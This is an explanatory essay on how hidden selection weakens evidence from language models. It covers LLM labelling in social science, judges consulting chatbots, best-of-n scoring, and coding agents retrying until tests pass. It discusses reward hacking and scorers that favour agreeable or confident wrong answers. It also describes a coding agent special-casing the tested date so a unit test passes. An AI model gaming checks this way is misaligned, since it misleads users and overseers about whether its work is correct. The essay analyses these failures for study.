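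Their paper is an opinion piece without data, and its advice for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They argue that statistical tests are neutral tools that people can misuse, while a language model carries biases from its training, so even using it correctly can't guarantee a valid result. They also blame the randomness of the output, but a much larger study has since shown that removing it doesn't solve the problem.

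Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from published social science. In one of them, people had marked sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could use such labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues had 18 models label the same texts, with five to seven reasonable prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels in all. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of this kind with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

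They set the temperature to 0, so almost all the variation came from the choice of model and prompt rather than from rerunning the same prompt. This is similar to what the tenant does by rewording the question or switching to another chatbot, except that none of the prompts was written to favour a particular result.

In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination made it non-significant in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. A researcher could therefore nearly always create or remove a significant difference by changing only the model or prompt.

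The same study shows how much selection can weaken a significant result as evidence. GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate of the 18 models. With a single prompt, it found a significant difference for about 68% of the real effects and in 26% of the cases with no effect, a likelihood ratio of 2.6. A researcher free to choose among all the models and prompts could report a significant difference for at least 96.2% of the real effects and in 94.4% of the cases with no effect. That lowers the ratio to between 1.02 and 1.06, so a reader who suspects this kind of search should learn almost nothing from the result.

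Limiting the choice to the seven best models helps, but a false positive was still available for 69.7% of the absent effects. Each of these models produced false positives about 27% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least 35 combinations of model and prompt would have offered a false positive for almost every absent effect. The actual share was lower because the errors clustered on certain hypotheses. Requiring several models and prompts to agree therefore makes cheating harder.

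Even an honest researcher who picked a single reasonable prompt and one of the best models would have reached the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, rising to about 50% with the smallest models. These figures give equal weight to cases where an effect exists and cases where it doesn't. Even on one task with a labelling score of 93%, the conclusions were wrong half the time. Prompt style, including the level of detail and the use of worked examples, explained almost none of the difference in risk.

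Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues treat the result from human labels as the truth, but it is also an estimate from a limited sample. If the result from human labels just misses the 5% threshold and the result from the model's labels just reaches it, this counts as a false positive even though the two sets of labels nearly agree. Errors were most common close to the threshold, where the false-positive rate approached 70%. But they remained frequent far from it, so borderline cases can't account for all of them. The models tested are also at least a generation older than those of late 2026. Larger models did better, but the improvement slowed with size. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) only cut the error rate of Meta's Llama from 37% to 32%.

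Human labels were the best protection against false positives. A researcher who discarded the model's labels and used just 100 human ones had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for one who mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the expected level, but they raised the share of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points.

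Replication, the usual defence against a dubious result, works poorly here. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that another team running the published prompt on the published model may well get the same labels and the same significant result. They propose committing to an analysis before the model that will run it exists. Baumann and colleagues ask researchers to record every combination they tried, since the published one can look respectable by itself.

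### Chatbots in court

Three American rulings from 2024 show the importance of keeping a record of chatbot use. In two, a judge asked chatbots what a phrase meant, and in the third, an expert witness used one to check a damages figure.

Newsom (2024), a federal appeals judge, described using chatbots to help interpret the word "landscaping" in a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline in a customer's garden, and the parties disputed whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Dictionaries didn't settle it. Newsom thought the work didn't look much like landscaping in photographs, but he couldn't say why and distrusted his gut feeling. A clerk asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT's answer was yes. Newsom put the same two questions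 to Google's Bard, whose answer about the trampoline was more equivocal. The court decided the case on other grounds.

Newsom seems to have asked each chatbot each question once. Nothing suggests that he kept asking until he got an answer he wanted, and ChatGPT's yes contradicted his first reaction to the photographs. But one yes can't show how often ChatGPT would have said yes. He also suspected that asking directly about the trampoline had been a mistake.

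Newsom went much further a few months later, in a case about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier for about a minute without touching him. Rosenbaum (2024) wrote the same court's ruling in that case, *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*. Precedent required the court to treat the cashier as "physically restrained", which lengthens the recommended sentence. Rosenbaum and Newsom both thought the precedent wrong. In a separate opinion, Newsom reported asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the phrase and getting a definition that matched his view.

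Newsom, unlike the tenant, asked again because he liked the answer. He tried Claude, which broadly agreed, but when he repeated the question its reply was slightly different. This unsettled him, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten more times each. He noted that he had asked Claude both times in the same chat, so the first exchange might have influenced the second reply. He avoided this problem in the later queries by opening a new chat each time. A clerk also queried an OpenAI model at temperature 0. Newsom published all 34 answers.

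The answers varied in length and examples but, in Newsom's reading, shared a "common core" of restraint by bodily contact or by some object or device. He came to think the variation supported the method. He reasoned that if you asked every American what the phrase means, no two would use exactly the same words, and the ordinary meaning would be what their answers had in common.

The comparison with a survey goes too far. Ten answers from Claude are ten draws from one model, so they are more like one person answering ten times than ten people answering once. Three models trained on much of the same internet text aren't fully independent either. Newsom also judged the common core himself, after he had already formed a view on the case, whereas Sharma and colleagues used coders who didn't know which group they were looking at.

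Some of the variation may also matter more than Newsom allowed. Four of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path as an example of restraint. Blocking a path requires no touching, and whether a person can be physically restrained without being touched was close to the central question in the case. Newsom asked only for a general definition, and thirty similar definitions could still lead to different verdicts on whether a cashier held at gunpoint was physically restrained.

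Critics objected that the answers change. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy called chatbot responses "malleable and unreliable", unlike empirical data, and argued that if the same question gets different answers over time, the answers are opinion and not fact. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues replied to such proposals in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*.

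The blog's argument would apply equally to surveys, where respondents also give different answers but the share who say yes is still a fact that others can check. Others can also check the share of a model's answers that are yes, provided that everyone uses the same model and wording. The "malleable" charge is more damaging, because the wording can change that share considerably, as the experiment by Adas and colleagues showed, and a judge is free to choose the wording.

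In the third ruling, by contrast, there was hardly any record to examine. In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York court that handles estates considered a claim that a trustee had kept a house in the Bahamas for too long. The beneficiary's expert estimated what the money would have earned in an investment fund and cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot. On the stand he couldn't recall what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had relied on or explain how it worked.

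The court had no prompt to rerun, so it wrote its own, asking Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot gave answers of $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small but held that they called Copilot's reliability into question. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that courts should hold a hearing on whether the method is generally accepted. He had already rejected the expert's figures for other reasons, such as counting years before the trust owned the house.

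The three figures differed by only about 0.3%, but the calculation had one right answer, so at least two were wrong, and their closeness doesn't show that the third was right. All three imply growth of roughly 8.6% to 8.7% a year, which the court could have compared with the fund's published returns. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that a calculator or spreadsheet would have done the job. Either would also have left a calculation for the other side to check. Nobody could tell how many times the expert had asked Copilot, or whether he had stopped when its answer matched his own.

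### Rerunning as a test of stability

Asking again is a quick way to find out whether an answer is stable, as long as the person keeps every result. Newsom's thirty chats took him an afternoon at most, and they showed his readers more than one answer could have. Kosch and Feger are hostile to using language models as analysts, but they want researchers who do use them to repeat their prompts routinely and record how they arrived at the final wording. The tenant could do the same by asking the chatbot one neutral question in ten new chats and forwarding all ten answers.

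Ten matching answers don't prove that the model always gives the same answer. A model that gives the opposite answer a quarter of the time still has a 5.6% chance of giving the same answer in all ten chats.

Repeating a prompt also can't show whether its wording is causing the answer, since a leading question may get the same answer ten times out of ten. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test several models and prompts and to report the full spread of results. For a single yes-or-no question, the tenant can borrow the symmetrical design of the belief experiment and ask in half the chats whether the clause is valid and in the other half whether it is invalid. If the chatbot says yes to both, it is agreeing with whatever the question suggests, and the tenant won't learn anything about the lease by rerunning either version.

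## Keeping the answer that a scorer likes best

A tenant who never presses "regenerate" may still be reading a selected answer. Suppose a legal advice app sends the tenant's question about the lease to a model sixteen times, rates the answers and shows only the one with the highest rating. The tenant asked only once and can't tell the landlord about the other fifteen answers because the app never showed them.

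### How best-of-n works

The app uses best-of-n with n = 16. The score for each answer usually comes from a reward model or a judge. Developers train a reward model to score new answers by showing it pairs of answers, each labelled with the one that people preferred. A judge is an ordinary language model instructed to rate answers, for example from 0 to 100.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as one of the most widely used ways to get better answers from a model without retraining it. A user can't tell from the chat window which products use it.

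Developers also use best-of-n in training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta trained Llama 2 further on best-of-n winners. This kind of selection changes how often the finished model answers yes to true and false claims, and anyone who tests the model can measure those rates. It doesn't create hidden attempts that a reader would have to account for.

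### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the quality of the sixteen answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer's error independently follows the same curve. Each score is the answer's quality plus the error, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50.

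The scorer's errors average zero for an answer picked at random, but not for the winner, because an answer can come top because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. Here quality and error vary equally, so on average only 1.25 of the winner's score is true quality, and the other 1.25 is scorer error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

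expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

| Answers drawn | Average winning score | Average true quality of the winner | Average quality if the scorer made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Selection helps in this example. A quality of 1.25 is better than 89% of random answers, although about 6% of best-of-16 winners are still worse than the average answer. Because the scorer is noisy, the app has to draw a hundred answers to match the quality a perfect scorer would get from sixteen.

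A reader who sees the score should halve it to estimate the answer's quality, whether the app drew one answer or sixteen. An answer that scores 2.50 has an expected quality of 1.25 in either case. But selection makes such overestimates much more common, because a random answer scores 2.50 or more only 4% of the time, while the best of sixteen does so 47% of the time.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate are disappointed on average. In one of its examples, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. If each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates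 with Bayesian methods, as the formula above does.

The less the answers differ in quality, the more of the winner's lead is luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, checked this on instructions that a model had rewritten for itself. When the winner was chosen using only sixteen test questions, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the average candidate was real, depending on the task and model.

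### How far selection can move the answers

Researchers often describe the strength of best-of-n by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. To calculate it, divide each answer's probability under best-of-n by its probability in a single draw, take the natural logarithm, and average over the answers that best-of-n returns. The result is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking every answer the model could give by its score. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. All n draws fall below that point with probability u^n, so selection multiplies the frequency of answers at that point by n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the selected answer, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

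The bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because no answer can become more than n times as common as before. Best-of-n can only select from answers the model already produces, so a modest n leaves most of the model's behaviour intact.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the scorer always prefers the same one. Selection can at most double that answer's share, from 50% to 100%, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

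They also show that the best of n answers beats a fresh one in the scorer's ranking at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 16 that is 94%, because the sixteen candidates and the fresh answer are all equally likely to rank first. In the bell-curve example, the winner would beat a fresh answer in true quality about 83% of the time.

The divergence measures how far the answers move, but not whether they become more accurate. Suppose one in a thousand of the model's answers cites an impressive but invented court ruling, and the scorer ranks those answers above all others. Best-of-16 would show such an answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time.

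### When more samples make the answer worse

In the bell-curve example, drawing more answers always helps. With a real scorer, the chosen answers may get worse past some value of n while their scores continue to rise. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this effect carefully. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those for best-of-n. As n increased, true quality rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL formula above, the gain in quality followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the scorer. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose the formula for the gain using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n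 = 60,000.

Those experiments used GPT-3 models and an artificial standard of quality. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found the same rise and fall on school maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. With the reward model OASST as the scorer, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, even though the winning scores kept rising.

Whether this happens depends on the kind of errors that the scorer makes. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as n grows without limit, assuming that quality has a maximum:

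- If the errors follow a bell curve, more samples keep helping.
- If large errors are somewhat more common, as in the Laplace distribution, the benefit levels off.
- If huge errors turn up now and then, the chosen answer ends up no better than a random one. With enough samples, some answer will get a freak score and win regardless of its quality.
- If the scorer is most erratic about bad answers, even bell-curve errors can make the chosen answer worse than a random one.

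In the legal app, the last case could arise if a scorer rated sound advice consistently but gave invented rulings anything from very low to very high marks. Among many answers, the highest mark would then tend to go to one with an invented ruling.

Ordinary tests of a scorer can miss this. With n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, so a test result averaged over all answers is a poor guide to how well the scorer judges the ones that reach the reader. In one simulated case where best-of-n failed, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

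How software presents an answer to the scorer can also matter. Gui and colleagues had a Tulu reward model choose among up to 256 answers to maths problems. Accuracy showed no clear decline when the model received the question with each answer, but when it received the answer alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. There was also no clear decline when they hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the missing question doesn't fully explain the drop.

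More training data for the scorer raises the peak gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's design with newer models and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the gain each produced at its best n. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before.

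Several groups have proposed selection rules that guard against over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues prove that theirs doesn't get worse as n grows, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports steady improvement from a similarly pessimistic rule. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that eliminates over-optimisation in theory but may be too conservative in practice.

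### Judges that can't choose between answers to one question

A scorer may be good at telling which questions get good answers and still be poor at choosing among several answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, which GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these ratings with reference scores that came with the data.

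Choosing the judge's top-rated answer out of four gave only 21% of the improvement that always choosing the best answer would give over choosing at random. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time. Over all prompts and answers, the correlation between its scores and answer quality was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and many developers would accept a judge with that correlation.

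This is because the judge's ratings and the reference scores agreed mostly about which prompts got better answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Similarly, a teacher might give every answer to an easy question about 90 marks and every answer to a hard question about 40. If answers to easy questions really are better, the marks will correlate well with quality, but they won't help anyone choose among four answers to the same question.

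Subtracting each prompt's average from the scores of its four answers, and doing the same for the reference scores, removes this effect. The correlation between the resulting within-prompt differences was only 0.27.

Ties made things worse, because the program picks at random when the top ratings are equal. GPT-5 used only about twenty different ratings, and it gave equal ratings to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four tie, the expected quality of the chosen answer is about 0.74, and the program picks the 0.90 answer only a quarter of the time.

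Asking the judge which of two answers is better can break the ties. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the gain captured from 21% to 61%. But having the judge compare four answers in every possible pairing worked worse than having it rate each one separately. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the pairwise comparisons captured 12% of the gain, while separate ratings captured 26%.

The 21% depends on the candidates and the judge, so it isn't a general figure for best-of-n. The four candidates came from two models, one of them with two sets of instructions, while a typical product draws all its samples from one model with one set of instructions. A trial of that arrangement captured 2.2% of the gain, but it covered only 24 prompts. On a shared set of 500 prompts, five other judges captured between 19% (Llama-3.3-70B) and 69% (GPT-5.2) of the gain.

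Long reports are harder to judge than chat replies. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, studied judges of research agents, which search for information in many steps and then write up the results. They planted one small error in a copy of each run record and each finished report. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score than the damaged copy. The best of fourteen judges succeeded on 45.7% of the reasoning errors, 54.5% of the errors in using tools and 47.5% of the errors in reports.

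A tie counted as a failure, so a judge that scored below 50% often gave the original no advantage, but it didn't necessarily do worse than a coin toss. Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore four to seven damaged copies at once, as it would in best-of-n. Some of that fall was inevitable because there were more rivals to beat. Real rival reports may also differ more than these near-copies did, which would make choosing easier.

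Scoring one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's success with reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7%. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to questions about medical images. Its program draws sixteen answers and uses a limited budget to check individual claims, such as which part of the body an image shows. One check can support some of the answers and count against others. This improved the choice in some cases, provided that the checks were reliable and the leading answers disagreed about the claim. All sixteen answers were wrong for 18% of the questions in one test set and 38.5% in another, so no selection rule could have helped with those questions.

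### What the chosen answer tells a reader

If a scorer tends to score correct answers higher, the answer it chooses should be better evidence than a random one. But if it rewards persuasive or agreeable writing, the chosen answers will be more persuasive or agreeable whether they are right or wrong.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts. The scorer gives each answer either a top mark or a lower one, and the app picks at random among the answers with the highest mark.

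| Scorer | Right answers that get the top mark | Wrong answers that get the top mark | Chosen answer is right, n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the truth | 50% | 20% | 60% | 74% | 79% |
| Rewards a confident tone | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Favours a pleasing mistake | 20% | 50% | 60% | 45% | 38% |

A right answer is 2.5 times as likely as a wrong one to get a top mark from the scorer that tracks the truth. Best-of-16 multiplies the odds that the shown answer is right by almost exactly that ratio, from 1.5 to 3.75. Drawing more answers can't raise the odds further, because every selected answer already has the top mark. A program that retries until an answer passes a pass-or-fail check has the same limit.

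The reader can also count the same evidence twice. If the scorer gives its top mark to answers that cite a statute, nearly every answer the app shows will cite one, and 79% of them will be right. A reader who knows the 79% figure and trusts an answer more because of its citation will put its chance of being right at about 90%, which is too high. The scorer has already used the citation to choose among the sixteen answers, so it can no longer help the reader tell which of the chosen answers are right.

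If the scorer rewards a confident tone, accuracy stays at 60%, but selection raises the share of wrong answers that sound confident from half to nearly all. A tenant who takes confidence as a sign of truth would then be fooled by nearly all of the mistakes they see.

A scorer that favors agreeable answers misleads users when the agreeable answer is false. If it always ranks "yes, the clause is invalid" above "no", the app returns a yes whenever any draw produces one, just as the persistent tenant got a yes by regenerating by hand. With the earlier rates of 80% and 30%, the likelihood ratio of a yes drops from 2.67 for a single draw to 1.003 for the best of sixteen.

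There is fairly good evidence that scorers track the truth. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task with checkable answers, including maths, science questions and code, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of them, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. In those cases, a highly rated answer was usually more likely to be correct than a random one, at least for n up to 32.

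All six exceptions were in code. Three of those reward models made results worse as soon as they had more than one program to choose from, and by n = 32 the programs they chose were correct 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less often than randomly chosen ones. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so a very large scorer can also fail this way.

The case against scorers that favour persuasive or agreeable answers rests more on arithmetic than on experiment, because none of these studies selected answers for those traits. The code results show that a scorer trained to predict preferences can favour wrong answers, but Gui and colleagues did not establish which features of the wrong programs led to their high scores.

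## Agents that retry until a check passes

A letting agency asks a coding agent for a function that works out when a tenant's notice period ends. The agent writes one and runs the agency's unit tests. One test fails because the function gives 3 March as the date one month after 31 January. The scaffold passes the error message to the model, which writes a new version. The agent repeats this process until every test passes or it reaches its limit on attempts. If the tests pass, the agent reports that the function is finished.

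Unlike best-of-n, a retry loop can end without an answer, so a pass should be stronger evidence that an answer is correct than a high rank. How much stronger depends on the tests and on how often the model's attempts at such a task are correct.

### What the user sees

The user normally reads the agent's closing message and the final code. Many coding tools also keep a list of the commands the agent ran, where a patient user could count the failures, but an agent that works in the background may deliver only the finished change. The code itself may not show how many versions the agent tried.

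Some loops start again after a failure, so each attempt is a new draw from the same model. Others show the model its failed code and the error message. The model may then correct its rule for short months, or it may add a line that returns 28 February only for the tested date. Both versions pass the check, but the second is still wrong for 31 March. The calculations below assume fresh draws, and feedback can make every number in them better or worse.

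### What a pass is worth

Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that a correct attempt passes the check, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. An attempt is correct and passes with probability ct, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − c)f. Therefore

P(correct | passed) = ct / [ct + (1 − c)f]

A pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by t/f, where t is the chance that correct code passes the check and f is the chance that incorrect code does. If t = 1 and f = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 10. That is plenty to justify trusting the code if the model was likely to succeed anyway, but far too little if it wasn't.

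| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance that at least one of ten attempts passes | Chance that a passing attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% |
| 1% | 68% | 9% |

In the last row, the model can rarely do the task correctly, but ten attempts usually produce an answer that passes the check, and 91% of the answers that pass are wrong.

If c, t and f stay fixed, the last column doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Let s = ct + (1 − c)f be the chance that any one attempt passes. The first pass comes on attempt k with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × s, and it comes on attempt k and is correct with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × ct. The failures cancel when one divides the second by the first, which leaves ct/s. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer within N attempts as

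(ct/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

More attempts push the bracket towards 1, but accuracy can't exceed ct/s. With these tests, a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts can't exceed 71% accuracy, so a model that is right 75% of the time on a single try is more accurate no matter how many attempts the first model makes.

Retrying doesn't weaken a pass here the way it weakened a yes in the landlord's case, because each of the agent's attempts is a new program with its own chance of being correct. The tenant's attempts were all about one lease, whose validity never changed, so hidden retries made a yes nearly worthless. The same problem arises if the agent repeatedly submits one program to a check whose verdict can vary, such as a model acting as judge. If the judge approves correct programs 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, an approval from a single request has a likelihood ratio of 9,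 but at least one approval in ten independent requests has a ratio of about 1.5.

A low t causes a different problem. Iyengar studied an agent that repaired real software faults, with a language model checking each repair. When the agent had only one attempt, accepting only repairs that the checker rated above 0.5 cut the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good repairs and the agent had no others to submit. With more attempts, a stricter check became worthwhile.

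### A long run of failures is evidence

Nobody knows c for a task the model has never tried. Failures are evidence that c is low, because a model fails more often on tasks that are too hard for it. Stroebl and colleagues calculate this effect using a mathematical model with two kinds of task, easy and hard. They estimated its parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from its results on a set of programming exercises. About 58% of the tasks were easy, with an 87% chance that an attempt was correct, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. Every correct attempt passed the check, and so did a quarter of the wrong ones.

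| First pass comes on | Chance that the task is hard, given the earlier failures | Chance that the passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 42% | 84% |
| Attempt 2 | 83% | 58% |
| Attempt 3 | 97% | 42% |
| Attempt 4 | over 99% | 38% |

After three failures, the task is almost certainly hard, and the figure settles near 37%, the value for hard tasks alone. A user who knows only that the agent was allowed ten attempts should put the chance at 72%. That is an average over programs that passed at once and programs that passed late, whose chances differ widely. The user could tell them apart if the closing message gave the number of attempts.

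The same figures show when an agent should stop retrying. Over a hundred tasks, the first attempt yields about 56 correct programs and 11 wrong ones that pass the check. The third adds 2.8 correct programs and 3.9 wrong ones that pass. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should give up after two failed attempts, even if further attempts take no time or compute. If a wrong program does ten times that much harm, the agent shouldn't attempt the tasks at all.

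### Weaker models and thin tests

Stroebl and colleagues also tested this directly in 2024 on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises in which each exercise comes with a few unit tests. Later versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests, so the researchers used the original tests as the agent's check and the larger set to judge whether a program was correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from most models on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then ran those that passed the original tests against the rest.

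Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the larger set. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

The mistakes were ordinary. One model, asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list, wrote one that also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests didn't catch this because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, but these were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

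To find the best limit on attempts, the researchers gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, and at high enough penalties it was zero. The limit varied considerably between models. With the Code Llama and Command models, false positives built up slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers couldn't explain why.

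These models are old, and the experiment gave them no feedback, so each program was generated independently of earlier failures. A coding agent in late 2026 reads the error messages and will have a much higher c on exercises like these. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and still applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass, but the tasks hard enough for it to matter have changed.

### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

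Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often. The chance that a wrong program passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by this chance gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by skill.

The two findings seem opposed because the studies use "false-positive rate" for different things. Iyengar's is f, the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on c. The stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, presumably because they are nearly right, but it can produce so few of them that its passing programs are still more trustworthy. If the stronger model is correct 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, then with Iyengar's values of f, 97% of the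 stronger model's passing programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weaker one's.

A team that upgrades its model therefore can't keep its old estimate of f, because the same tests now have to catch subtler errors. This is easier to fix with a reward model, whose passing score can be reset, than with a unit test, which has no passing score. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong maths answers from a larger Llama model cleared a fixed passing score more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared once Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

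The false positive rate f varies widely between tasks. On a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests let through no wrong programs for most problems but a large share for a few. A low average f can therefore be badly wrong for the function the letting agency needs. The agency can protect itself by holding back some tests and running them once, after the agent has finished. In the 1% row of the first table, a program that passes the first set of tests has a 9% chance of being correct. If it also passes a second set with the same f and with errors independent of the first set's, that chance rises to 50%.

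### Several judges with the same blind spots

Many tasks have no unit tests. Only a person or another model can approve a report on rent arrears, for example. An obvious way to lower f is to ask several judges and retry until most approve.

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tried this on one maths problem. GPT-4o-mini nearly always solved it, but gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials after a scripted user insisted on one. They then had six copies of the model vote on each final answer, and generated a new answer whenever too few approved. The model generated 2,405 answers to reach 1,000 approved answers, and 15.6% of the approved answers were wrong.

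Single checkers had approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. By the formula, one checker alone would have left about 32% of the approved answers wrong, so the vote roughly halved the errors. Watts and Sokol prove that stricter voting can make errors arbitrarily rare, provided some good answer gets more approval than any bad one. The guarantee fails if even one wrong answer gets at least as much approval as every good one. They also find that assuming all wrong answers are equally easy to catch underestimates the resources needed for safety. Under that assumption, cutting the error rate to one in a trillion takes about 50 times the resources of using no checkers. The estimate rises to 109 times when some wrong answers are allowed to be more convincing than others.

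Convincing wrong answers are common. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems. A third of these answers each got approval from at least six judges. A judge picked at random approved 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.84. Taking the majority of nine such calls raised the figures to 95.5% and 53.4% and lowered the ratio slightly, to 1.79.

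A vote amplifies the majority's view of an answer. If 60% of judges would accept a particular mistake, a large enough panel accepts it almost every time. Adding judges improves the final answers only if it increases the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted. This happened on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using nine judge calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. On the maths problems, the extra calls made almost no difference.

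Researchers measure the overlap with a formula for the effective number of votes, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) credits to earlier work by Kohli. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, then

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Ten judges count as ten independent judges when the correlation between them (φ) is 0, and as one when it is 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them worth 3.51 independent ones even when all ten agree. If each approval had a likelihood ratio of 3, ten independent approvals would have a combined ratio of 59,049 to 1, while 3.51 would have a ratio of roughly 47 to 1.

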